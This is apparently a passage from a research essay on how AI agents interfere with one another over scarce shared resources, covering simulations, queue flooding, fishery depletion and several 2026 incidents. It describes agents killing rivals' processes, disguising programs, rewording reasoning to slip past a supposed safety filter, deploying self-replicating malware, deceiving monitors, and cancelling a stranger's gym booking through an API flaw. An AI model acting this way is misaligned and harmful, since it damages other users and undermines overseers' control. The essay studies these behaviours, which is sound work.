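A game's rules can also make attacking more or less attractive. In the game described in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), a player can win by eliminating all the others, so attacking may be part of playing well. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game in which a zap normally freezes its victim for 50 steps, but shortens the freeze to five steps because language models take so long to choose each move. Judging by Gathering, the shorter freeze should make zapping much less worthwhile.

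Instructions can give agents a motive for conflict. Guo and colleagues told each agent that only its own points counted. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), some agents received a "selfish" prompt that stressed their own survival and reproduction but didn't tell them to attack other selfish agents. When resources were scarce, one of them reasoned that another selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it without provocation. The prompt had given the agent a reason to see its own type as rivals, but the decision to attack came from the model. A group of cooperating agents later killed the attacker.

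One sentence of framing can change how often a model attacks. When Masumori and Ikegami added "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. If each rate comes from six trials, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

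Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a real survival instinct rather than strategic play. The drop is at least as consistent with a model that continues whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. Without the added sentence, the prompt describes a world of death and killing, so a desperate struggle is a likely continuation. Pasichnyk's prompt also placed the agents in a "survival arena", although he describes it as free of behavioural hints.

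*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also found that one sentence of framing could change how agents treated one another. Its agents shared a fishery and could vote on laws, including ones that sacrificed a member of the group. Their willingness to sacrifice a member depended on the framing sentence and on how scarce the fish were. Giving the community a stock of resources at the start could make the agents much less willing to exile others.

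Still, having the option to attack doesn't fully explain how often agents attack, because models with the same options behave differently. Fortune (2026) reported on Emergence World, a simulation in which each model ran a society of ten agents with over 120 tools, scarce resources and laws against theft, destruction of property and deception. The society run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept order and lost none of its members. Euronews (2026) reported 183 crimes in four days among Grok 4.1 agents, who then all died, and more than 680 in 15 days among Gemini 3 Flash agents, or about 45 a day in both societies. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed only two crimes but neglected to keep themselves alive. Crimes such as deception aren't always interference, so these counts only roughly measure how often agents attacked competitors.

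Agents can also interfere with each other without using an action labelled as an attack. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up a limited budget by generating text and stop operating when it runs out. Each day they recommend actions to one another. When they competed as individuals, some recommendations were self-serving. Such advice is interference if it leads a rival to waste its budget, although agents can also use recommendations to give honest help.

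Researchers could address the objection by giving agents general tools, such as a command line, without mentioning that the tools can be used against a rival. They could then compare how often agents harm each other when resources are short and when there is nothing to gain from it. Simulations of congestion leave out attacks, so any harm has to come from the agents' combined use of the resource.

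## Agents that overload a shared system without attacking

Agents can bring a shared system to a near standstill just by using it. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no means of coordinating. They quickly set up small background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to submit their jobs. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Unlike some coding agents described in the same report, which sabotaged one another, these agents only requested service.

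### Why every agent polls faster

Frequent polling makes sense for each agent individually. Suppose ten agents are waiting for job slots that open at unpredictable times, and each slot goes to the first request that arrives after it opens. An agent's share of the slots is then roughly its share of the requests. If every agent asks once a minute, each gets 10% of the slots. If one agent switches to once a second, it gets 87%, so the others have a good reason to do the same.

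Once all ten ask 30 times a second, each gets 10% again, but the system now receives 1,800 times as many requests. An agent that slowed down alone would get a smaller share. If it went back to asking once a minute, it would get about one slot in 16,000.

Anthropic attributes such failures to how similar the agents are. Agents that run on the same model and face the same situation tend to do the same thing, so if one makes a bad decision, the others probably will too. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branches the same name.

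The agents' similarity probably made the flood of requests start sooner, but the polling example suggests that dissimilar agents would also flood the system, because each gains by polling more often than the rest. Anthropic proposes a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, and adds that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and motives. In the polling example, an agent that broke the agreed rules would get more slots, so someone would have to enforce them.

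Agents can overload a shared system just by being similar, even when none of them gains from joining the crowd. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent in a group of 16 tried to get one job done on either of two servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B two. When agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten whose requests failed then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The groups finished sooner when agents could not see the request counts.

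In another test, server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. The researchers showed the nine remaining agents a record of one successful request to A. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew a recovery was possible, all nine chose A. The number of jobs completed in a round is

completed = min(a, 6) + min(b, 2)

where a and b are the numbers of requests to A and B. Nine requests to A complete six jobs, while seven to A and two to B complete eight. Each agent had a two-thirds chance of success at A and would have been certain of success at B, so moving would have helped the agent as well as the group. Even random choice would have worked better. If each agent had picked A with a probability of 7/9, independently of the others, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

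Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers, without saying what the numbers were for. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs when each agent in a group had a different number than when all had the same one. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why identical agents need a difference like this. If two agents choose among eight targets with the same probabilities, they pick the same target at least one time in eight, whatever those probabilities are.

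### Seven small models and one shared resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) is the most detailed study of how overload depends on capacity. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve C of them at a time, where C ranges from 1 to 6. If more than C agents try, the system overloads. The agents run on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and two of the agents share a model.

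In each round, an agent's model receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A separate program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to numbers from 0 to C. The result, m, is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will stay within capacity. The program then combines m with the agent's disposition, p:

chance of trying = pm + (1 − p)(1 − m)

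An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast and tries when the model predicts room, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Does p change with experience? | Do agents form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, replaced in the calculation by coin flips | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
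| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Under the payoff rule, an agent gains a point if it tries to use the system and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point.

When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, Level 1 had the fewest overloads. Above that point, Levels 4 and 5 had the fewest, with almost none when capacity was plentiful. The crossover was also at about half with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software, but that with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn.

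The ratio of 0.5 largely results from the design, however. The agents' starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they average 0.5. If the models make similar forecasts, the formula gives the agents an average chance of trying of 0.5 whatever the forecast is, so an average of 3.5 of the seven agents try. Johnson found that Level 5 demand stayed at around three or four agents even when there was room for more. A group with this level of demand will usually overload a system with a capacity of one or two, but rarely one with a capacity of six.

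Level 1 also has an unusual advantage because each of its agents tries with a probability of exactly C/7, so average demand always matches capacity. By the binomial formula, they overload the system in 26% of rounds when C is 1 and 36% when C is 5. The other agents don't know how many competitors they have, so comparing them with Level 1 partly measures the value of that information. At high capacity, Level 5 avoids overloads partly by leaving capacity unused.

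Johnson's most striking result is that at a capacity of 1, Level 5 agents that followed their models won 84.2% of rounds, mostly by staying away while others overloaded the resource. The system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and under the payoff rule only agents that hold back can win an overloaded round, so agents could have won at most 8.5% of rounds by using the resource. Winning by staying away is a much weaker kind of success than getting a charging slot.

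The groups in Level 5 were also part of the design, since a separate program assigned agents to them based on the agents' dispositions and results. It usually produced two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. With fifteen agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the number of agents, but raised it by about 9 points when capacity was 67%. Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form such groups by themselves.

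The models are very small and only predict digits. Johnson argues that small models are realistic for devices such as cars and medical monitors. He also reports that in a related study GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the same game, so small size may not explain the failures. But the agents in these games can only try to use the shared system or hold back, while an agent with a command line could also negotiate a schedule or stop a rival.

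### From congestion to depletion

Heavy demand only congests Ezaki and colleagues' servers and Johnson's resource, and they work as well as before once it falls. Depletion lasts longer because use reduces a stock. Congestion and depletion are both exploitation, but an agent that arrives an hour after a burst of demand may find a congested server free and a depleted fishery still empty.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the best-known test of depletion by language-model agents, GovSim. In its fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each privately chooses its catch every month. The agents then see one another's catches and can talk. If the stock is S and they catch H in total, the next month's stock is

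min(100, 2(S − H))

The fishery collapses if the stock falls below five tons, and a small excess is enough to cause this if nobody cuts back. Each agent can take ten tons a month from a full lake forever. If each takes eleven, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30 over the next three months, and the lake is empty in the fourth month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this fishery and two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, while most models never did. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced these results and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

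Newer models do better when there is enough for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tested eight of them in a similar fishery where each agent also needs seven units of fish a round to survive. With a sustainable catch of 50 units and a total need of 35, groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. When the agents could pass laws, this rose to 75.0%, though the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. With laws, five of the eight models succeeded in every run.

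When the lake's capacity shrank until it could sustainably feed only four of the five agents, the success rate fell to zero without laws and 2.5% with them. The group could succeed by removing a member before anyone starved, so these failures reflect both overfishing and an unwillingness to exclude others.

Newer models can still exhaust a shared resource quickly if they can't communicate. In Yuan and colleagues' version of GovSim without communication, five Qwen3.5 agents made the resource last an average of only 26.5% of the 12 rounds. A prompt that told each agent to work out a division of labour from the situation and its own label raised this to 85.2%. Asking the agents to predict what the others would do raised it only to 32.2%, possibly because an agent that expects others to take the resource has a reason to take it first.

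*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly where overuse begins. Four copies of one model shared an energy store that refilled fastest when half full. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity supply going, and together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the store. The researchers varied only the store's maximum refill rate, setting it at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round.

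GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the store at the two higher refill rates and drew it down at the two lower ones. The shortage was greater at the lowest rate, where the average store fell below half full by rounds five to seven. Four agents could have closed the gap between need and refilling if each had cut its nightly use of 10 kilowatt-hours by about 0.46. The researchers also calculated that even self-interested users could sustain the store if they gave enough weight to the future.

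In that experiment, overuse grew with scarcity. Fighting should decline again when a resource becomes too scarce to be worth defending, but an agent can keep consuming it until nothing is left.

### One agent per user

Agents that share a resource often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The study used up to five models in 77 scenarios, and the agents in most teams could message each other.

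The table shows results for two of the models. The budget and software queue scores are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, counting only cases where the clinic also rebooked the routine patient they displaced.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
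|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Full clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booked a trip, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request but often hadn't read it yet. Blocking the order until that agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 runs.

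Excess demand was only part of the reason the teams failed. In the computing-budget scenarios, 4 to 16 agents each had jobs to run, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on work they never finished. Teams did better with an extra agent that directed the others, which suggests that they failed partly because nobody took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

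The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition because the coordinator, unlike a team, sees every request and has no particular user to favour. In the clinic, giving every agent clear instructions raised the teams' scores above the coordinator's, to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Separate agents can therefore share a resource well if they know what to do.

Some agents also interfered with one another. In the computing-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. A language model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the interference freed the budget for more valuable work.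 Perolat and colleagues' apple gatherers likewise harvested more once they had learned to shoot each other.

### When demand blocks access

Heavy demand can block access to a resource as well as use it up. Suppose the system in the polling example can answer 100 requests a second, including refusals. Below that rate, an agent misses a slot only because another agent has taken it. At 300 requests a second, two thirds of requests get no answer, and at 3,000, about 97% get none, so an agent can miss a slot that is still open.

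This is exploitation if the resource is the system's capacity to answer, which the agents have used up. But if the resource is job slots, the agents may have kept one another from slots that nobody used, which resembles passive interference among foraging birds.

The flood still counts as exploitation under the consumption test because the agents only requested service. An operator can measure how much the flood also blocked access by counting the slots that stayed empty while agents were requesting them. Anthropic reports how many jobs the system accepted but not how many it could have accepted, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from blocked access.

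Whether an agent meant to harm its rivals is not a reliable test for telling interference from exploitation. Intent can matter, as when an agent sends pointless requests only to shut out a rival. But passive interference involves no intent. And an agent that books the last appointment because its user needs it is only exploiting a shared resource, even if it hopes its rival will fail.

The same demand can also come from different motives. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when 20 researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. One researcher sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. She did this on purpose, but a customer sending holiday photos could have filled the server in the same way.

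In other cases from that study, agents overused resources without meaning to harm anyone. A researcher asked an agent to keep a timestamp in a file and watch whether it went out of date. The agent started two background programs with no instruction to stop, and reported that the setup was complete. It could explain why doing this for ten files would waste resources, but it left the two programs running. Researchers also told two agents to reply to each other's messages, which they did for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. Because people set up these situations deliberately, the cases show that agents can waste resources but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

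*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents might learn to get ahead of others by flooding a communication channel, and that the agents of well-resourced users might take most of the available appointments. It reports no experiments on either possibility. Flooding would be interference if the messages served only to keep other agents from using the channel, while taking appointments that the users need would be exploitation, even if the result was unfair. A quota for each agent could limit the harm in both cases.

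## Incidents in 2026: stopped processes, cancelled jobs and a gym waitlist

In experiments, researchers decide what the agents share and what they can do to one another. In three incidents from 2026, agents interfered with others outside any planned experiment. All three count as interference under the consumption test, because the harm came from stopping or cancelling something rather than using up a resource, though Anthropic and the news reports don't use the ecological terms.

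| | Mathematics agents | Codex agents | Gym agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Files, utilities and a rate limit | Time on a computing cluster | A place in a popular class |
| Act of interference | Stopping other agents | Cancelling other agents' jobs | Cancelling a stranger's place on a waitlist |
| Cost of the act | Low, but other agents did the same | Probably low | One request to the booking system |
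| Did the agent know whom it was harming? | Unclear, and some misunderstood the conflict | Unknown | It knew that the place was someone else's |
| Evidence | The developer's monitoring of its own model | One post without logs | The user's account and the agent's messages |

### Mathematics agents in one directory

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report of more than 300 pages on the company's pre-release tests. The two models are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use.

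Anthropic set Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems. The software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working directory by accident, so they shared files, utilities and a rate limit. Many of the agents stopped the others in their directory and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. Some disguised their processes, and some wrote background scripts that stopped duplicate processes.

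Some agents also misunderstood why their processes kept ending. They assumed a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it.

Anthropic calls such conflicts "multiagent turf wars", says they are very rare, and attributes this one to a "slightly broken scaffold" (the software that ran the agents). It says its monitoring found no openly malicious actions and no long-term attempts to evade oversight. The incident is consistent with that, but the agents that changed their vocabulary were trying, in the short term, to evade what they believed was a safety measure. This is harder to excuse than stopping a stray process, although the agents may have thought the filter was reacting to harmless mathematics.

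Anthropic doesn't say what prompted the attacks, and the setup allows at least three explanations:

- **The rate limit.** Each agent had fewer requests because the others were using them. If this was the cause, a larger quota might have prevented the conflict.
- **The files.** Agents working in one directory can overwrite each other's work however large the quota is. In that case they needed separate directories.
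- **A mistake.** An agent that finds an unfamiliar process working on its own task may take it for a leftover from an earlier attempt. Stopping it would then be ordinary housekeeping, and the scripts against duplicates fit this explanation.

Different explanations could be true of different agents, or of the same agent at different times. An agent might begin by stopping a process that seemed to be left over, then start defending itself once its own processes disappeared.

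Stopping a process takes a single command, so each attack took very little effort. The conflict as a whole may have diverted much more effort from mathematics into attack and defence. Anthropic doesn't report how many problems the agents solved, so it isn't clear whether any of them gained from fighting.

The invented example of two agents sharing a quota assumed that an agent can't retaliate once a rival has stopped it. The background scripts weaken that assumption because a script can keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped, which makes striking first less decisive. But retaliation discourages an attacker only if the victim knows where the attack came from. An agent that blames a safety filter will try to hide from the filter instead of retaliating against its attacker.

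It is also unclear whether the attackers knew they were stopping other agents. In some other cases of reckless behaviour, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that the model represented its actions as wrong. Its account of the mathematics agents includes no such evidence.

This is still the strongest evidence of the three. Anthropic could read the agents' commands and reasoning, and it had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own model. But it published a summary without transcripts and didn't say how many agents were involved, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. Anthropic monitored both ordinary internal work and test runs, and it doesn't say in the summary which of these included the mathematics problems. It later staged a similar conflict in an experiment that it describes as inspired by behaviour seen in real deployment.

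### Cancelled jobs on a GPU cluster

In June 2026 a researcher posted that one of three Codex agents had cancelled the other two agents' jobs on a shared GPU cluster. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a GPU cluster is a group of computers with the kind of processors that most AI models run on. The post is a single account without logs, so the discussion below mostly covers what would have to be true for the incident to count as competition.

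Clusters of this kind usually have a scheduler, a program that keeps a queue of jobs and starts each one when enough processors are free. Cancelling a job normally takes one command. Ordinary users can generally cancel only jobs submitted from their own account, so the three agents probably shared one.

If the agents shared an account, the scheduler would have listed all their jobs under one name. The agent may have known that two of the jobs belonged to other agents and cancelled them to get its own done sooner. It may equally have mistaken them for old jobs of its own and cancelled them to clean up. Both would be interference, and the other agents would have lost the same work either way, but only the first would show an agent knowingly competing for a scarce resource.

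The plenty test distinguishes the two explanations, because only an agent that was tidying up would have reason to cancel jobs on an empty cluster. The scheduler's records would show whether other jobs were waiting at the time, and the agent's reasoning just before the cancellation might show what it thought the jobs were.

As with a shared quota, bystanders may gain from the attack. The scheduler gives the freed processors to the next job in the queue, which on a busy cluster may belong to a third party.

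The account is believable because GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent several times per run in the computing-budget scenarios of *Worse Together*. Those results can't confirm that the Codex agent in this account did the same.

### The gym waitlist

Andrew Bird, who works for a Melbourne company that sells AI products, was tired of competing for places in popular gym classes and asked an AI agent to book them for him. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people send tasks to an agent through WhatsApp, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, this happened in April 2026 but became widely known only in August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it.

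The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place as a test, and that Bird was now third. Bird told it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

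The reason was a gap in the booking software's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. The software refused to let a program make a reservation or join a waitlist for another customer, but it didn't check whose reservation a program was cancelling. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the waitlist but not put them back, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end.

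Cyber Daily reports that the agent apologised and promised to do a dry run next time instead of sending a real request. When Bird asked, it wrote to the software company to report the flaw. As far as The Next Web could tell, nobody contacted the person who had lost their place.

Booking early and cancelling a stranger's reservation both relied on flaws in the software. Booking too early breaks the gym's rules and takes a place that someone else might have had, which is exploitation, while cancelling another person's reservation is interference. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation that describes the harm as denying other users fair access. That description fits both acts, so anyone counting cases of interference would have to check the details of each incident.

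News reports differ on the order of events. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says the agent cancelled the reservation before Bird asked to move up. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the cancellation after his request. In its message, the agent called the cancellation a test and then wrote that Bird had "moved from #4 to #3 already", which fits either order.

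The agent's likely motive depends on the order of events. If the cancellation came first, the agent was trying out a security flaw, and Bird's better position may have been a side effect. If the cancellation came second, the agent probably removed a competitor because its user wanted to get ahead.

People also disagree about how much responsibility Bird bears for this. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted in The Next Web, argued that Bird had asked for something that no legitimate feature of the booking system could provide. Engadget replied by asking whether people are supposed to request a gym class "without any hacking". Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), was closer to Engadget's position and described the removal as a way of achieving the task that the user hadn't explicitly approved.

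The cancellation helped Bird little. Removing the person in first place moved everyone behind them up by one, so Bird went from fourth to third. If the gym fills free places in order, this makes a difference to him only if exactly three places open up. With four or more he would have got in anyway, and with two or fewer he still misses out. A single free place would go to the person who had been second. To put Bird at the top, the agent would have had to remove three people.

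The agent needed only one request and ran almost no risk. The booking system didn't block it or lock Bird's account. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that software can't be legally liable. Liability might fall on the user, the developer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the booking system. Delaney called the question unsettled in Australia.

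Of the agents in the three incidents, this one had the clearest idea of whom it was harming. It knew the place belonged to another customer, though it could identify that customer only by a string of letters and numbers. It may not have known the harm was permanent, because it seems to have learned this only when Bird told it to put the person back.

Dozens of outlets reported the story, but all of them rely on Bird's account and the messages he says the agent sent him. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists just two reports, the ABC's article and Bird's blog post. In the post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but didn't say it had removed anyone. He later deleted the post without explaining why and declined an interview with the BBC. The software company wouldn't discuss specific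 security matters. Bird also works in an industry that can benefit from stories about powerful agents, a point Engadget's writer made about such stories in general.

The story may still be true. The agent's account of the missing check is specific and would explain why the removal worked and the reversal didn't. But no published report includes confirmation from the gym, the software company or the person who lost their place.

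Even if every detail is right, the case involves only one agent and a human stranger. It suggests that an agent may interfere with its user's competitors without being told to harm anyone, if the software allows it. It can't show how agents behave towards each other, because Bird is the only person on the waitlist known to have used one, and the person removed had no chance to respond. It is also poor evidence that scarcity causes interference. The class was full, but the agent said it was running a test, and it might have tested the same flaw on a class with free places.

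### Why incident reports can't give a rate

It is tempting to conclude from three incidents in one year that such behaviour is common, or from only three that it is rare. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = opportunities × rate of interference × chance that someone reports it

Suppose there are two reports of interference. They could come from 1,000 occasions on which an agent could have interfered with a competitor, if agents did so on 10% of them and each case had a 2% chance of being reported. They could also come from a million occasions, with interference on 0.1% of them and a 0.2% chance of a report. The rate of interference is a hundred times higher in the first scenario, but the number of reports alone isn't enough to determine which scenario is correct.

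Nobody has published a count of the opportunities. Anthropic does give rates for some other behaviour it found by monitoring Mythos 5, such as attempts to get around restrictions, which appeared in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). It says that agents stopping each other's processes was rarer still, but gives no figure.

However, a rate per completion would be little help in judging how agents behave when they share resources. Suppose 10,000 of ten million completions came from agents that had accidentally ended up in the same directory, and the agents attacked one another in 500 of them. The rate would be 0.005% of all completions but 5% of those from agents sharing a directory. Anyone deciding whether to run several agents in one directory needs the 5% figure.

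With so few incidents, their rate would be very uncertain even if the number of opportunities were known. If one incident occurred in 1,000 independent opportunities, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

Some incidents are also much more likely to be reported than others. Anthropic found the conflict among the mathematics agents because it monitors most of its internal traffic. A company that doesn't monitor its agents would have nothing to report, so a developer with better monitoring can appear to have worse models. The person at the gym could have seen only that their place was gone, not that an agent was responsible. Maurer's warning about interference that observers can't see applies here too.

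Some incidents are also easy to overlook after publication. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 didn't mention the mathematics agents. It described the level of misaligned behaviour as low, based on a separate automated assessment, and referred readers to the system card for details.

The number of reports also doesn't match the number of conflicts. Anthropic counts the conflict among the mathematics agents as one instance, although many agents stopped others and some automated doing so. The gym case was a single cancellation, but it led to dozens of articles and entries in at least two databases. The AI Incident Database groups similar incidents under the first one reported, so if a second agent cancelled a stranger's booking, the incident might not get its own entry.

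Tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know how many runs they made. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. That rate applies to the situations the institute chose to test, which may be more likely to cause trouble than ordinary use. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a company could count how often its agents share a directory, an account or a cluster, and check a random sample of those occasions for interference.

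## Three coding agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which three agents each had to move the same software to a different programming language, so they couldn't all carry out their instructions. Anthropic ran this conflict 120 times with each of several models, so the results show how often each outcome occurred, which the incidents can't.

The software was a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server and answers requests, and it had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). Three copies of one model worked from separate virtual machines. One had to migrate the backend to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Nobody told them about each other or gave them a way to exchange messages. Their administrator rights let them change one another's accounts. Anthropic watched each group for four hours.

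According to Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, Anthropic tested six versions of its Claude model: Mythos 5, the earlier Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6. Each version had 120 episodes, for 720 in total.

### From protecting work to locking out rivals

Agents running on every model soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. At first they were wrong, because the others were only following their own instructions. Bacteria that detect competitors by the damage they suffer can make a similar mistake. But the agents' assumption tended to be self-fulfilling, because once one agent struck back, the others had real evidence of sabotage.

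The agents tried to protect their own versions while undoing their rivals' work. Some wrote programs that repeatedly stopped competing processes, and some disabled the other agents' accounts. Anthropic describes part of what they wrote as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

Several of these tactics involved deception. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version pass for the TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised a program that attacked rival processes as a routine system monitor. Other agents planted harmful code that appeared to belong to a rival.

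Some agents thought about the harm before acting. A Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the other agents' access and called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", so it evidently thought its rivals might be people. It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the software unusable.

A simple calculation, which isn't Anthropic's, shows why locking out rivals is tempting. Suppose all three agents have finished their versions, and each reinstalls its own at random moments, six times an hour on average. Each version then runs for a third of the time. If one agent starts reinstalling 60 times an hour, its share rises to

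60 / (60 + 6 + 6) = 83%

The other two agents have the same reason to speed up, much like the agents that flooded a job queue with requests. If all three reinstall 60 times an hour, each is back to a one-third share. An agent that locks out both rivals gets 100% and can stop reinstalling.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four outcomes. The last column of the table follows from the set-up because the backend can't be written in three languages at once.

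| Outcome | What it means | Instructions that can be carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | One at most |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to go on | One at most |
| Truce | All the agents agree on how to end the conflict | One if they choose a winner, none yet if they wait for a human |
| Unsettled | The conflict is still going on after four hours | None securely |

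Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. According to Business Insider, these two models settled about 60% of their episodes by force.

Chance can't explain such a wide gap. Even if all the remaining episodes with the two older models had ended in a truce, their share of truces would have been only 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 49%. The interval for Mythos 5 runs from about 94% to nearly 100%. But these intervals describe repeats of a single scenario, so they don't show how often Mythos 5 agents would reach a truce on a different task.

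The newer models, Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, also settled their conflicts sooner. Most of their episodes ended within two hours, while dozens of episodes with the two older models were still unsettled after four hours. Some of those might have ended in a truce or a lockout if Anthropic had let them continue.

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the agents agreed on a truce. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces, so the 98% measures how the conflicts ended. A company whose software had been unusable for an hour might care more about what happened before the truce.

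These reversals are hard to explain by what the agents stood to lose from fighting. In models of animal conflict, an individual holds back when it would lose more in a fight than the prize is worth. An agent that has locked out its rivals has already taken most of those losses and holds the prize. Something else must have led it to give up its advantage, perhaps concern about the harm it had done or about how a supervisor would react.

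Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* likewise reports that conflict resolution didn't closely track general capability. The early lockouts support this, but Mythos 5 was among the most advanced models in the test and had by far the best-documented record of truces. The results fit the more limited claim that greater skill made agents quicker to end the conflict, by whichever means they chose.

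Anthropic suspects that the difference is partly due to whether a model considers what the others are trying to do and how they will react. It says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it separately. Training could also have made the newer models more cooperative, and Anthropic's account doesn't discuss how the models' training differed.

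### Truces and tournaments

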